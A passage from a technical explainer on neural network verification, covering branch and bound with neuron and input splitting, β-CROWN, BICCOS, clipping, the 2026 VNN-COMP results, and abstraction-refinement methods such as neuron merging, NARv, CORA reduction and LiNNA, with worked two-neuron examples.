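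Neuron splitting makes the verification of ReLU networks complete. Once every unstable neuron in a case has been split, the network is linear there, and solving a linear program either proves the property for that case or yields a real counterexample. However, k unstable neurons can lead to 2^k cases, about a million for 20 neurons and a billion for 30.

Most searches need far fewer cases. The verifier settles many cases early, some combinations never occur, and fixing a neuron in an early layer often stabilises neurons in later ones. Shmuel and Katz explain that verifiers therefore recompute the bounds after each split to limit the growth of the search tree.

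### Splitting inputs

We can also split the input set, here by cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0. In the left half, z₁ and z₂ each range from −2 to 1, which gives y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3. In the right half, they range from −1 to 2, which gives y ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 ≤ 8/3. Both neurons are still unstable in both halves, but each triangle's area drops from 2 to 1.

Only the left half is verified, so we have to split the right half. The table gives the bounds for both ways of halving it.

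| x₁ | x₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2.67 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2.5 |

Halving along x₁ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. Halving along x₂ gives a bound of 2.5 on both halves, which is only just enough and would not have proved y ≤ 2.45. If we had made the first cut at x₂ = 0, both halves would have had a bound of 2.67 and stayed open.

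Input splitting needs more cases as the claim gets closer to the true maximum. Repeated halving along x₁ proves y ≤ 2.1 with six parts, but no finite number of boxes is enough to prove y ≤ 2. The second neuron switches along the line x₁ = x₂, which reaches the corner (1, 1), where y is at its maximum. A square of side w in that corner gives a bound of 2 + w/2, which is above 2 however small the square is. Neuron splitting cuts exactly along that line, so it proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

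Input splitting works with any activation function. A sigmoid or tanh neuron stays curved however often we split it, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such functions.

The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 parts. Doing this for a colour image with 3,072 inputs would give about 10^925 parts. Halving the range of a single pixel barely changes any bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this growth in the number of parts as the reason for splitting neurons instead.

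Input splitting can still suit a large network if it has few inputs. One competition benchmark generates camera images with networks of up to 68 million parameters, but its properties have only five inputs. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

### Using the split in the bounds

A neuron split adds a constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. A linear program can include this constraint, but ordinary backward substitution can't, because its last step inserts the range of each input separately, and those ranges don't reflect the constraint.

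When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁. Backward substitution gives a lower bound of −2, at x₁ = −1, although no input with x₁ = −1 makes both neurons strictly positive. This bound is worse than the lower bound of 0 found before any splitting.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, fixes this with multipliers. In this case both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least 0, so subtracting nonnegative multiples of them can only make the expression smaller:

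y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With both multipliers at 0, the lower bound is −2. With both at ½, the right-hand side is x₁ and the bound is −1. With both at 1, the terms on the right-hand side cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. The tool uses gradient ascent to find good multipliers and slopes for the lower lines together. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound, so the tool can stop at any time.

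Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same answer as the linear program with the split constraints. By also optimising the intermediate bounds, β-CROWN can do better than that program. (They introduce the problem with the same two sums as our example, x + y and x − y. Their illustration is slightly unlucky, because requiring x − y ≥ 0 doesn't narrow the range of x + y at all.)

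We can also use the multipliers to prove that a case is empty. If we add the neuron v = ReLU(y − 2.5) to the example, the case in which all three neurons are on requires 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, which no allowed input satisfies. Subtracting β(2x₁ − 2.5) from any quantity raises its lower bound by at least 0.5β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases. This proves that the case is empty. Plain CROWN can miss empty cases, so combining it with neuron splitting does not give a complete verifier unless a linear program checks for them.

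Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on networks that classify small colour images. They tested 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour per property. The three verifiers below choose their splits by the same basic rule.

| Network | How the verifier bounds each case | Average time | Average cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
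| Base | Linear bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Deep | Linear programs | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Deep | Linear bounds without split constraints | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |

On the deep network, using the split constraints cut the number of cases by a factor of 12. On the base network, the number went up, presumably because β-CROWN kept working on hard properties where the other tools had timed out. It took about 0.4 milliseconds per case on the base network, while the linear-programming verifier took 2.3 seconds. Hardware explains some of this difference, since β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and Wang and colleagues took the other results from earlier papers.

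Many cases with loose bounds can be better than one case with tight bounds. On a handwritten-digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN without splitting verified 16% of the images. The joint constraints of k-ReLU raised this to 44.1%, the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reached 42.9%, and PRIMA reached 51%. β-CROWN with splitting verified 69.9% and took 102 seconds per image on average, less than any of the last three methods. Its results were helped by mixed-integer programs, which it used on these small networks to compute some of the intermediate bounds.

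### Choosing the next split

Depending on the order of the splits, a proof can take twenty cases or half a million. For example, a network can find the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing x₁ with x₂, then the larger of the two with x₃, and so on. This network has one unstable neuron per comparison, and we want to prove that its output is at most 1.

Suppose we start by splitting on the first comparison. Whichever number is larger, we still have to find the largest of d − 1 numbers, so the split settles neither case. The same happens at every later comparison except the last, so we end up with 2^(d−1) cases.

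Suppose instead that we split on the last comparison first. If x_d is the larger value, the output is x_d, which is at most 1, so that case is verified and only the other needs another split. Working backwards through the remaining comparisons in the same way gives d cases in total. For 20 numbers, this order produces 20 cases, compared with 524,288 for the first order.

Mao and colleagues use this network to show that branch and bound can take exponential time. They assume a procedure that computes exact bounds and keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, so it needs 2^(d−1) cases regardless of the order in which it splits the neurons. A joint relaxation needs no splits on this network. They therefore suggest using joint relaxations inside the cases, and write that all existing tools use single-neuron relaxations. They seem to overlook MN-BaB, a 2022 verifier that combines branch and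 bound with joint constraints.

Real networks rarely have such an obvious best order, so verifiers rely on heuristics. BaBSR, a widely used one, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for the two halves of each split, and picks the split with the largest improvement.

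Computing the bounds can prevent mistakes like the one in the earlier h₁ + 0.1h₂ example, where a simple sensitivity score ranks the wrong neuron first. FSB would avoid that mistake if both neurons were among its candidates.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of cases on the base network from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the deep network, the cases fell from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds, perhaps because computing the trial bounds takes time.

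Trying one split at a time can also be misleading. In the two-neuron example, the worse half stays at 3 whichever neuron we split first, so neither split seems to help, but splitting both completes the proof. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) takes its name from a mixed-integer programming technique that considers later splits as well as the next one.

**Learned heuristics.** A verifier can also safely learn which neuron to split, because a bad choice wastes time but cannot make a proof wrong. One of the linear-programming verifiers in Wang and colleagues' comparison used a graph neural network to choose its splits. On the deep network, it needed an average of 132 cases and 1,055 seconds, compared with 401 cases and 2,751 seconds for BaBSR. β-CROWN needed 6.1 seconds with the hand-written rule, so at that point computing bounds faster made far more difference than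 choosing splits better.

*Learning to Split* (2025) trains a splitting rule with reinforcement learning, starting from recorded examples of splitting decisions, before applying it to related verification problems. This suits checking many similar properties, since the training time is spread over all of them. NeuralSAT's developers also have a paper on verification with reinforcement learning accepted at NeurIPS 2026.

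### Learning from closed cases

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes BICCOS, a method that turns each closed case into a constraint for the other cases. Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of a case after closing it. BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN.

Let a₁ be 1 if the first neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and define a₂ the same way for the second. We know that y ≤ 2.5 holds whenever the first neuron is off, so any counterexample must have a₁ = 1. In general, if a closed case had the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off, the new constraint is

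(sum of aᵢ over P) − (sum of aᵢ over N) ≤ (number of neurons in P) − 1.

This excludes exactly the combination the verifier has already dealt with. It only restricts where a counterexample could still be, and isn't a fact about the network, whose first neuron is off for half of the input square.

Within a single search tree, such a constraint is often useless because after the case a₁ = 0 closes, every remaining case already has a₁ = 1. BICCOS therefore starts several shallow trees with different first splits and shares the constraints between them. In the example, splitting the first neuron in one tree gives a₁ = 1, and splitting the second neuron in another gives a₂ = 1. Together, these constraints leave only the case in which both neurons are on, where y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

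BICCOS also tries to shorten its constraints. A case that closed after ten splits might have needed only three of them. The method drops some of the splits that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the rest still close the case. If so, it has a stronger constraint that applies to more of the search, and it tries to shorten that one too. It processes cases near the top of the tree first because they involve the fewest splits.

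The table shows the percentage of properties verified with different parts of the method switched on. The upper limit excludes properties known to be false.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With learned constraints | Several trees added | Automatic settings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| Small colour images, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
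| oval22 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

The learned constraints helped on every benchmark in the table. Across the ten benchmarks Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested, searching several trees raised the percentage on two, by half a point each, and lowered it on four. These results don't support their claim that it "significantly boosts performance". The automatic version can also add cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver. These probably explain most of its gain on oval22, where such cutting planes reached 83.3% without BICCOS.

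NeuralSAT also learns from closed cases, using a technique from programs that solve logic formulas. It treats each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. When its abstraction rules out a combination of on and off neurons, it records a clause that forbids the combination, then uses logical reasoning to skip every branch that contains it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues point out that a clause can rule out branches that involve its own neurons but doesn't tighten the numerical bounds in cases where those neurons are still unsplit. The constraints in BICCOS can rule out branches and also tighten those bounds.

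Clauses can also be reused after the first proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies them to series of related questions. If a combination of neuron states can't produce a violation on some input set, it can't produce one on a smaller part of that set either, so the verifier doesn't have to rule it out again.

### Shrinking the cases

Before splitting a case further, a verifier can also shrink it by discarding inputs that cannot violate the property. This is the clipping described in the previous section. Clip-and-Verify applies it throughout branch and bound, using the constraint that each split adds.

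In the two-neuron example, the case with the first neuron on had the bound y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. A violation of y ≤ 2.5 therefore needs x₁ > 2/3 and x₂ > 0. On that smaller box, z₂ ranges only from −1/3 to 1, and recomputing the bound gives

y ≤ 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25 ≤ 2.25.

This closes the case without splitting the second neuron, so the proof takes two cases instead of three.

The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that Clip-and-Verify reduced both the problem size and the running time by over 50% on networks that certify the stability of control systems. Figures collected by the benchmark site Wizwand, in *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, suggest a smaller reduction in running time. Three versions of α,β-CROWN verified the same 40 properties of this kind. Without clipping, it needed 142 million cases and 115 seconds. With relaxed clipping, which shrinks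 the input box, it needed 92 million cases and 99 seconds. With complete clipping, which tightens the bounds of individual neurons, it needed 5.3 million cases and 84 seconds. Complete clipping therefore reduced the number of cases by 96% but the time by only 27%, so each case must have taken much longer on average.

CORA combines splitting with its repeated enclosure of the unsafe inputs, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

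When a neuron switches inside a star set, the tool nnenum can split the set in two along the line where the neuron switches. A star set already contains linear inequalities, so it can store the new constraint directly, without multipliers. Splitting at every unstable neuron would amount to exact analysis, so nnenum first tries faster abstractions, including zonotopes and linear bounds, and splits only when they fail to prove the property.

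### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP's results show which combinations of these methods work best on a wide range of problems, but they can't show how much each method contributes, because every strong tool combines several. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, and the best tool on each received 100 points.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties settled | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
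| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
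| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The score depends heavily on how many benchmarks a tool supports, because every benchmark counts equally however many properties it contains. Bright therefore finished behind CORA despite settling more properties. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, 88 points behind PyRAT. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT's correct answers on safeNLP would have been worth about 89 points.

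A first-time entry, vibecheck, did surprisingly well. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Besides its mix of abstractions, the tool has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which its developers describe as "maybe new". It settled only 56 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 points against 600.

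Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, which finished eleventh. But it ran without a graphics processor and supports fewer kinds of network, so this isn't a clean comparison between AI-written and human-written code. Bak has years of experience with verification, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could have built the same tool. The organisers found no incorrect answers from vibecheck, but the competition can miss wrong proofs.

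Even with splitting, the winner, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on some problems. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran it on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The networks had been trained with the aim of making them robust and easier to certify, but α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 properties, about 5%. For one pair of networks, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the standard version and 14.3% for a wider one. For another pair, trained to withstand larger pixel changes, it was about 1.3% for both, so a wider network isn't always harder to verify.

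## Verifying a smaller abstract network and refining it

The methods so far keep the network as it is and simplify the sets or bounds that the verifier computes from it. We can also simplify the network itself. If a smaller network's output is never below the original's, then proving that the smaller network stays under some limit proves the same for the original. If the smaller network exceeds the limit and the original doesn't, we put some of the missing neurons back and try again.

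This loop is called counterexample-guided refinement. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for checking conventional systems such as software. Suppose a program fails only when a counter passes 10, but always resets the counter at 5. A simplified model that leaves out the counter contains a path to the failure. Replaying the path in the real program shows that it is impossible, so we add the counter to the model and check again. We may then be able to prove that the program never fails without adding its other variables.

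Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks in 2010. They enclosed the sigmoid function in a collection of rectangles and refined this abstraction arbitrarily after each spurious counterexample (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*). The method could handle networks of only a few dozen neurons.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz made the network smaller instead. Their method applies to ReLU networks with one output y and checks properties of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons can convert most other properties to this form.

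1. Split the hidden neurons into copies, so that each copy affects the output in only one direction.
2. Merge similar copies within each layer to get a small network.
3. Check the claim on the small network with a complete verifier, such as one that uses branch and bound.
4. If the claim holds there, return "proved".
5. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If it is real, return "violated".
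6. If it is spurious, separate at least one neuron from its group and go back to step 3.

We classify each hidden neuron by whether raising its value raises or lowers the output, but a neuron often does both. Suppose a neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer with weights 2 and −1, and raising either of those two raises the output. We can replace the original neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights, giving one copy the outgoing weight 2 and the other −1. The network still computes the same function, but raising the first copy can only raise the output, and raising the second can only lower it.

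The method works backwards from the output and sorts hidden neurons into four classes, according to whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising or lowering their values increases the output. This can split one neuron into as many as four.

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer. If lowering their values raises the output, it takes the smaller weight. Its outgoing weight to each neuron in the next layer is the sum of the two original weights to that neuron.

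To see why this is sound, take two neurons with values v₁ and v₂ and positive outgoing weights a and b. The merged neuron uses the larger of their two weights for each input, so its value v is at least as large as both v₁ and v₂. Therefore (a + b)v ≥ av₁ + bv₂. This holds only if the incoming values are nonnegative, because a larger weight on a negative number gives a smaller product. The outputs of earlier ReLUs are never negative, but the network's inputs may be.

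Merging neurons as far as possible leaves at most four in each hidden layer. A more cautious method stops merging as soon as a sampled input violates the claim in the merged network. On the ACAS Xu networks, merging as far as possible was almost always faster, although Elboher and colleagues had expected the cautious method to work better.

**Choosing what to restore.** For each original neuron, the method compares its value v at the counterexample with the value v̄ of the merged neuron that replaced it. It also compares each incoming weight w with the merged weight w̄. The score is

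|w − w̄| · |v − v̄|,

and the neuron with the highest score leaves its group.

For example, suppose three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) have merged into one with weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), their values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged value is 4. The three neurons' highest scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the method restores the first neuron and keeps the other two merged. If this doesn't remove the counterexample, the method restores more neurons.

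The loop always ends if the inner verifier does. It never merges neurons again after step 2, so it eventually runs out of merges to undo, and any counterexample is then real. However, the fully restored network still contains the copies from step 1, so for ACAS Xu it can have up to 1,200 hidden neurons instead of 300.

### Merging the two-neuron example

In y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1 and raise the output, so they belong to the same class and need no copies. But the inputs can be negative, so we first have to shift them. With x₁′ = x₁ + 1 and x₂′ = x₂ + 1, both inputs range from 0 to 2, and the network becomes

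y = ReLU(x₁′ + x₂′ − 2) + ReLU(x₁′ − x₂′).

The larger incoming weights are max(1, 1) = 1 for x₁′ and max(1, −1) = 1 for x₂′. Elboher and colleagues leave out constant terms, but we can treat a constant as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The merged constant is then max(−2, 0) = 0. The outgoing weight is 1 + 1 = 2, so the merged network is

2·ReLU(x₁′ + x₂′).

Its maximum is 8, at x₁′ = x₂′ = 2, which corresponds to the original point (1, 1). The original network outputs 2 there, so this is a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 2.5. The first neuron scores 2 × 2 = 4, from the change in its constant, and the second scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the method separates the second neuron. Since the group had only two members, this restores the original network, and the verifier has to prove the claim on that.

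The merged network is even less precise here than boxes, which give an upper bound of 4. But it can help refute the false claim y ≤ 1.9. If the inner verifier returns the point (1, 1), the original network's output of 2 refutes the claim without further refinement. If it returns (−1, 0), where the merged network gives 2 but the original gives 0, the loop still has to refine the merged network.

Skipping the shift would make the method unsound. The unshifted merge is 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂). On the part of the input set with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5, this is at most 1, while the original network reaches 2 at (1, −1). The loop would therefore wrongly verify y ≤ 1 on that part.

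### How well the loop worked on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou as the inner verifier and compared the loop with Marabou alone, allowing 20 hours per question. On 90 questions about ACAS Xu properties, the loop settled 58 and Marabou alone settled 35. On the questions both settled, the median time was 1,045 seconds with the loop and 63,671 seconds with Marabou alone. The abstract networks that gave the final answers had 385 neurons on average, more than the original network's 310 (counting inputs and outputs). Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many original neurons remained merged.

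The evaluation also included 900 robustness questions. On those that both the refinement loop and Marabou alone settled, the loop cut the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds, and its final networks averaged only 104 neurons. The loop was much faster on many easy questions, but it settled 805 questions in total, compared with 893 for Marabou alone, because it ran out of time more often.

### Merging and freezing

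Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) address several weaknesses of this method in *Abstraction and Refinement*. Their tool, NARv, sorts neurons into two classes, depending on whether increasing or decreasing their values increases the output, so the first step at most doubles the size of the network instead of quadrupling it.

NARv can also freeze a neuron, which means replacing it with a constant. If raising the neuron raises the output, the constant is the neuron's upper bound, and otherwise it is the lower bound. The tool then adds the constant's contribution to the next layer and deletes the neuron. In the two-neuron example, freezing the first neuron at 2 gives

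y ≤ 2 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 4.

This is much better than the merged network's 8, and it doesn't need shifted inputs. But NARv's selection rule would choose the merge here. The rule estimates the loss of accuracy from the neurons' average values and the changes in their weights, and does not include the constant terms. Both options have an estimated loss of 1, and the published algorithm breaks the tie in favour of merging.

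NARv also has to undo its steps in a suitable order, because merges in adjacent layers affect each other. Suppose two neurons feed two others, with weights (1, 0) from the first and (0, 1) from the second. If we merge the receiving pair first, the final weight is max(1, 0) + max(0, 1) = 2. If we merge the sending pair first, it is max(1 + 0, 0 + 1) = 1. Undoing the merges as if they had been made in the other order may produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

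Liu, Xing and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of the earlier loop on 900 ACAS Xu robustness questions at each of four sizes of input change. All three methods used Marabou and had a one-hour limit. The table shows results for the smallest and largest changes. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons, and the last column gives the average over the questions that each tool settled.

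| Input change | Method | Settled | Average time | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | NARv | 888 | 50 s | 271 |
| 0.01 | Earlier loop, cautious merging | 892 | 629 s | 860 |
| 0.01 | Earlier loop, full merging | 884 | 1,373 s | 828 |
| 0.04 | NARv | 886 | 169 s | 229 |
| 0.04 | Earlier loop, cautious merging | 327 | 2,742 s | 884 |
| 0.04 | Earlier loop, full merging | 233 | 3,035 s | 684 |

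In these tests, the earlier loop usually finished with more than twice as many neurons as the original network. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 104 neurons that Elboher and colleagues found, especially since they allowed a larger input change of 0.1. They chose inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best, which may have made their questions easier. Cautious merging also did better than full merging in these tests, whereas Elboher and colleagues found the opposite.

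The networks NARv produced were only 10% to 30% smaller than the originals, but the method also helped with larger networks. On 100 questions about a handwritten-digit classifier, with a ten-hour limit, Marabou alone settled 69 and NARv settled 95. On 48 questions about a classifier of small colour images, Marabou alone settled 16 and NARv settled 34. Another verifier, Planet, settled 1 of the colour-image questions alone and 21 inside the loop. On the easiest digit questions, the loop increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds.

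### When the loop saves nothing

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and the claim to verify is that its output never exceeds 800. The true output ranges from 680 to 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The refinement loop then restores the whole network and takes longer than verifying the original would have.

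As a remedy, CEGARETTE also changes the claim. The merged network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 above the original's, so if the merged output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original stays below 800. The merged network's maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

However, to compute the difference, the tool had already found an upper bound of 714 on the original network's output. This bound proves the claim more simply, since 714 is below 800. The same is true in general. Let u be the upper bound on the original's output and l the lower bound on the merged network's output. When l > u, CEGARETTE proves the claim if the merged output never exceeds c + l − u. Since the merged output is always at least l, this requires u ≤ c, which proves the claim by itself. When l ≤ u, the method leaves the claim unchanged.

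CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries in the experiments, while the loop without this change finished 1,618. The change can only help to prove claims that the bound u already proves, so checking u against c before starting the loop would probably have achieved most of this gain. Cohen and colleagues didn't include that check in their comparison. On one of their three digit classifiers, CEGARETTE finished fewer queries than the original loop, 529 compared with 595.

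The loop is most likely to restore nearly everything in these situations:

- The claim is close to the true maximum. In the two-neuron example, the merge survives only for limits of 8 or more, four times the true maximum.
- The neurons in a class have very different incoming weights. The merged neuron takes the largest of them all, so it can be far above every neuron it replaces.
- The input set is wide. With full merging, the earlier loop settled 884 questions at a change of 0.01 but only 233 at 0.04.

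The number of neurons also isn't a very good measure of difficulty, because a verifier has to relax or split only the unstable ones. Merging can even lose precision unnecessarily. Merging an always-off neuron with an active one adds the always-off neuron's outgoing weight to the output, whereas deleting that neuron would lose no precision.

Every failed round also adds another verification to the total time. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) extends the loop so that the verifier reuses information from checking one abstract network when it checks the next. A simpler precaution is to stop refining once the abstract network has about as many unstable neurons as the original, and verify the original directly.

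The speedups above are all relative to Marabou or Planet. None of these three papers tests the loop with a verifier like α,β-CROWN, so the gains may not carry over to the strongest current tools.

### Replacing neurons with intervals

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes how the verifier CORA shrinks networks without sorting neurons into classes or copying them. CORA looks for neurons in a layer whose outputs all stay close to the same value on the given input set. It deletes them, multiplies their output intervals by their outgoing weights, and adds the result to the next layer's constants, which become intervals. This works for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, and for networks with several outputs. The reduced network is valid only for that input set and its subsets, so branch and bound can reuse it for every subproblem.

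The disadvantage is that the deleted neurons lose all dependence on each other, as they would with boxes. If CORA deleted both neurons in the two-neuron example, only the box range of 0 to 4 would remain.

CORA starts by keeping a very small share of the neurons and raises that share each time the proof fails, without using counterexamples to guide the refinement. Once the share reaches 100%, CORA verifies the original network, so it never verifies a larger one.

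On three digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, the reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, and Ladner and Althoff still verified all the images they tested. Results on another pair of digit classifiers, with six layers of 200 neurons, show how many fewer images can be verified when more neurons are deleted. The tolerance is how far a neuron's output may differ from the shared value, and the percentages of images are relative to the number CORA can verify on the full network.

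| Activation | Tolerance | Neurons kept | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 55% | 76% |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 55% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 56% | 100% |

A larger tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network but hardly any more from the ReLU network, where a quarter of the images are no longer verified at the largest tolerance. Nearly all the ReLU neurons that CORA deletes must therefore output almost exactly zero. Most of them are presumably always off, and other verifiers can also skip neurons that are always off.

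### Replacing neurons with combinations of others

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) presents LiNNA, a tool that removes neurons whose values can be approximated from others in the same layer. LiNNA runs sample inputs through the network and records every neuron's values. It keeps the neurons whose values vary most and approximates each of the others by a weighted sum of those it kept. It can then delete a neuron and add its outgoing weights, scaled by the coefficients of that sum, to those of the neurons that approximate it.

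This abstraction is called semantic because it depends on what the neurons do, while merging neurons by their weights is called syntactic. On digit classifiers with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without much loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for a syntactic method.

A smaller network with similar accuracy doesn't prove anything about the original, though. In the two-neuron example, the multiple of h₁ that best approximates h₂ over evenly spread inputs is h₁/4. The abstract network is then 1.25h₁, which outputs 0 at (1, −1), where the original outputs 2. To get a sound bound, we must add the largest possible error, 2, so the certified maximum is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, which is looser than the bound from boxes.

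Chau and colleagues prove an error bound for deeper networks, but the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers. With ReLUs, five layers and a weight norm of 3, an error of ε in each replaced neuron can become 120ε at the output, before counting the changes to the weights. The bound also holds only for inputs on which the replacement errors are known to be small, and sampling can't establish this for a whole input set. Chau and colleagues describe LiNNA as a companion to verifiers, not as a verifier, and don't report how many properties it helps to settle.

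Their refinement results may still be useful for verification. They removed half of the neurons from several digit classifiers and collected images that the smaller networks labelled differently from the originals. One method tried each deleted neuron and restored the most helpful one. It fixed a typical image after one or two restorations and took about four seconds. A second method restored the neuron with the largest error, which took less than a second per image but needed more restorations. The second method also gave better accuracy on new images, and deleting too many neurons and then using it to restore some worked better than deleting fewer from the start.

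### Proofs about the original network

A bug in the merging code could make a wrong abstract network look safe, and a correct proof about that network would then be worthless. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. It has two parts:

- a proof that the abstract network satisfies the property
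- a proof that, if the abstract network satisfies the property, so does the original

Marabou can already produce the first part, as a tree of cases with evidence for each. The second part is new and applies to networks that CORA has reduced. The checker goes through the layers and confirms that CORA deleted the right weights, that the intervals for the deleted neurons are wide enough, and that the next layer's constants include the deleted neurons' full contribution. These checks don't depend on how CORA chose the neurons. Marabou can't handle interval constants directly, so each one becomes either a pair of inequalities or an extra input with a limited range.

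To save time, the loop runs without generating proofs until the verifier reports that the property holds. It then tries to generate both parts of the proof. If that fails, it refines the network and continues.

An error in the paper's example shows why such checks are useful. The example deletes three neurons with output ranges of 0, 0 and 0.09 to 0.11, and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5, so their total contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45. But the inequalities written out for Marabou use −0.05 to 0.45. With those numbers, the abstract network's output at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) would be at least 0.6, although the original network outputs 0.2. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, and the proposed checker would reject it.

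Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect the combined proofs to be much smaller than proofs about the full network, since a smaller network should need fewer cases. They had not yet implemented the method, so they give no proof sizes or checking times. Any saving would depend on the size of the final abstract network. If the refinement loop has restored nearly every neuron, the proof has to cover nearly the whole original network, plus the steps that justify the abstraction.

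## Systems that run the network again and again

A neural network that steers a vehicle or robot runs repeatedly, each time taking the current state, such as position and speed, and computing a control input, such as a steering angle. The physical system, called the plant, then moves to a new state, and the network runs again on that state. The network and the plant together form a closed loop. In many designs, the control input stays fixed until the network's next run, which engineers call sample-and-hold.

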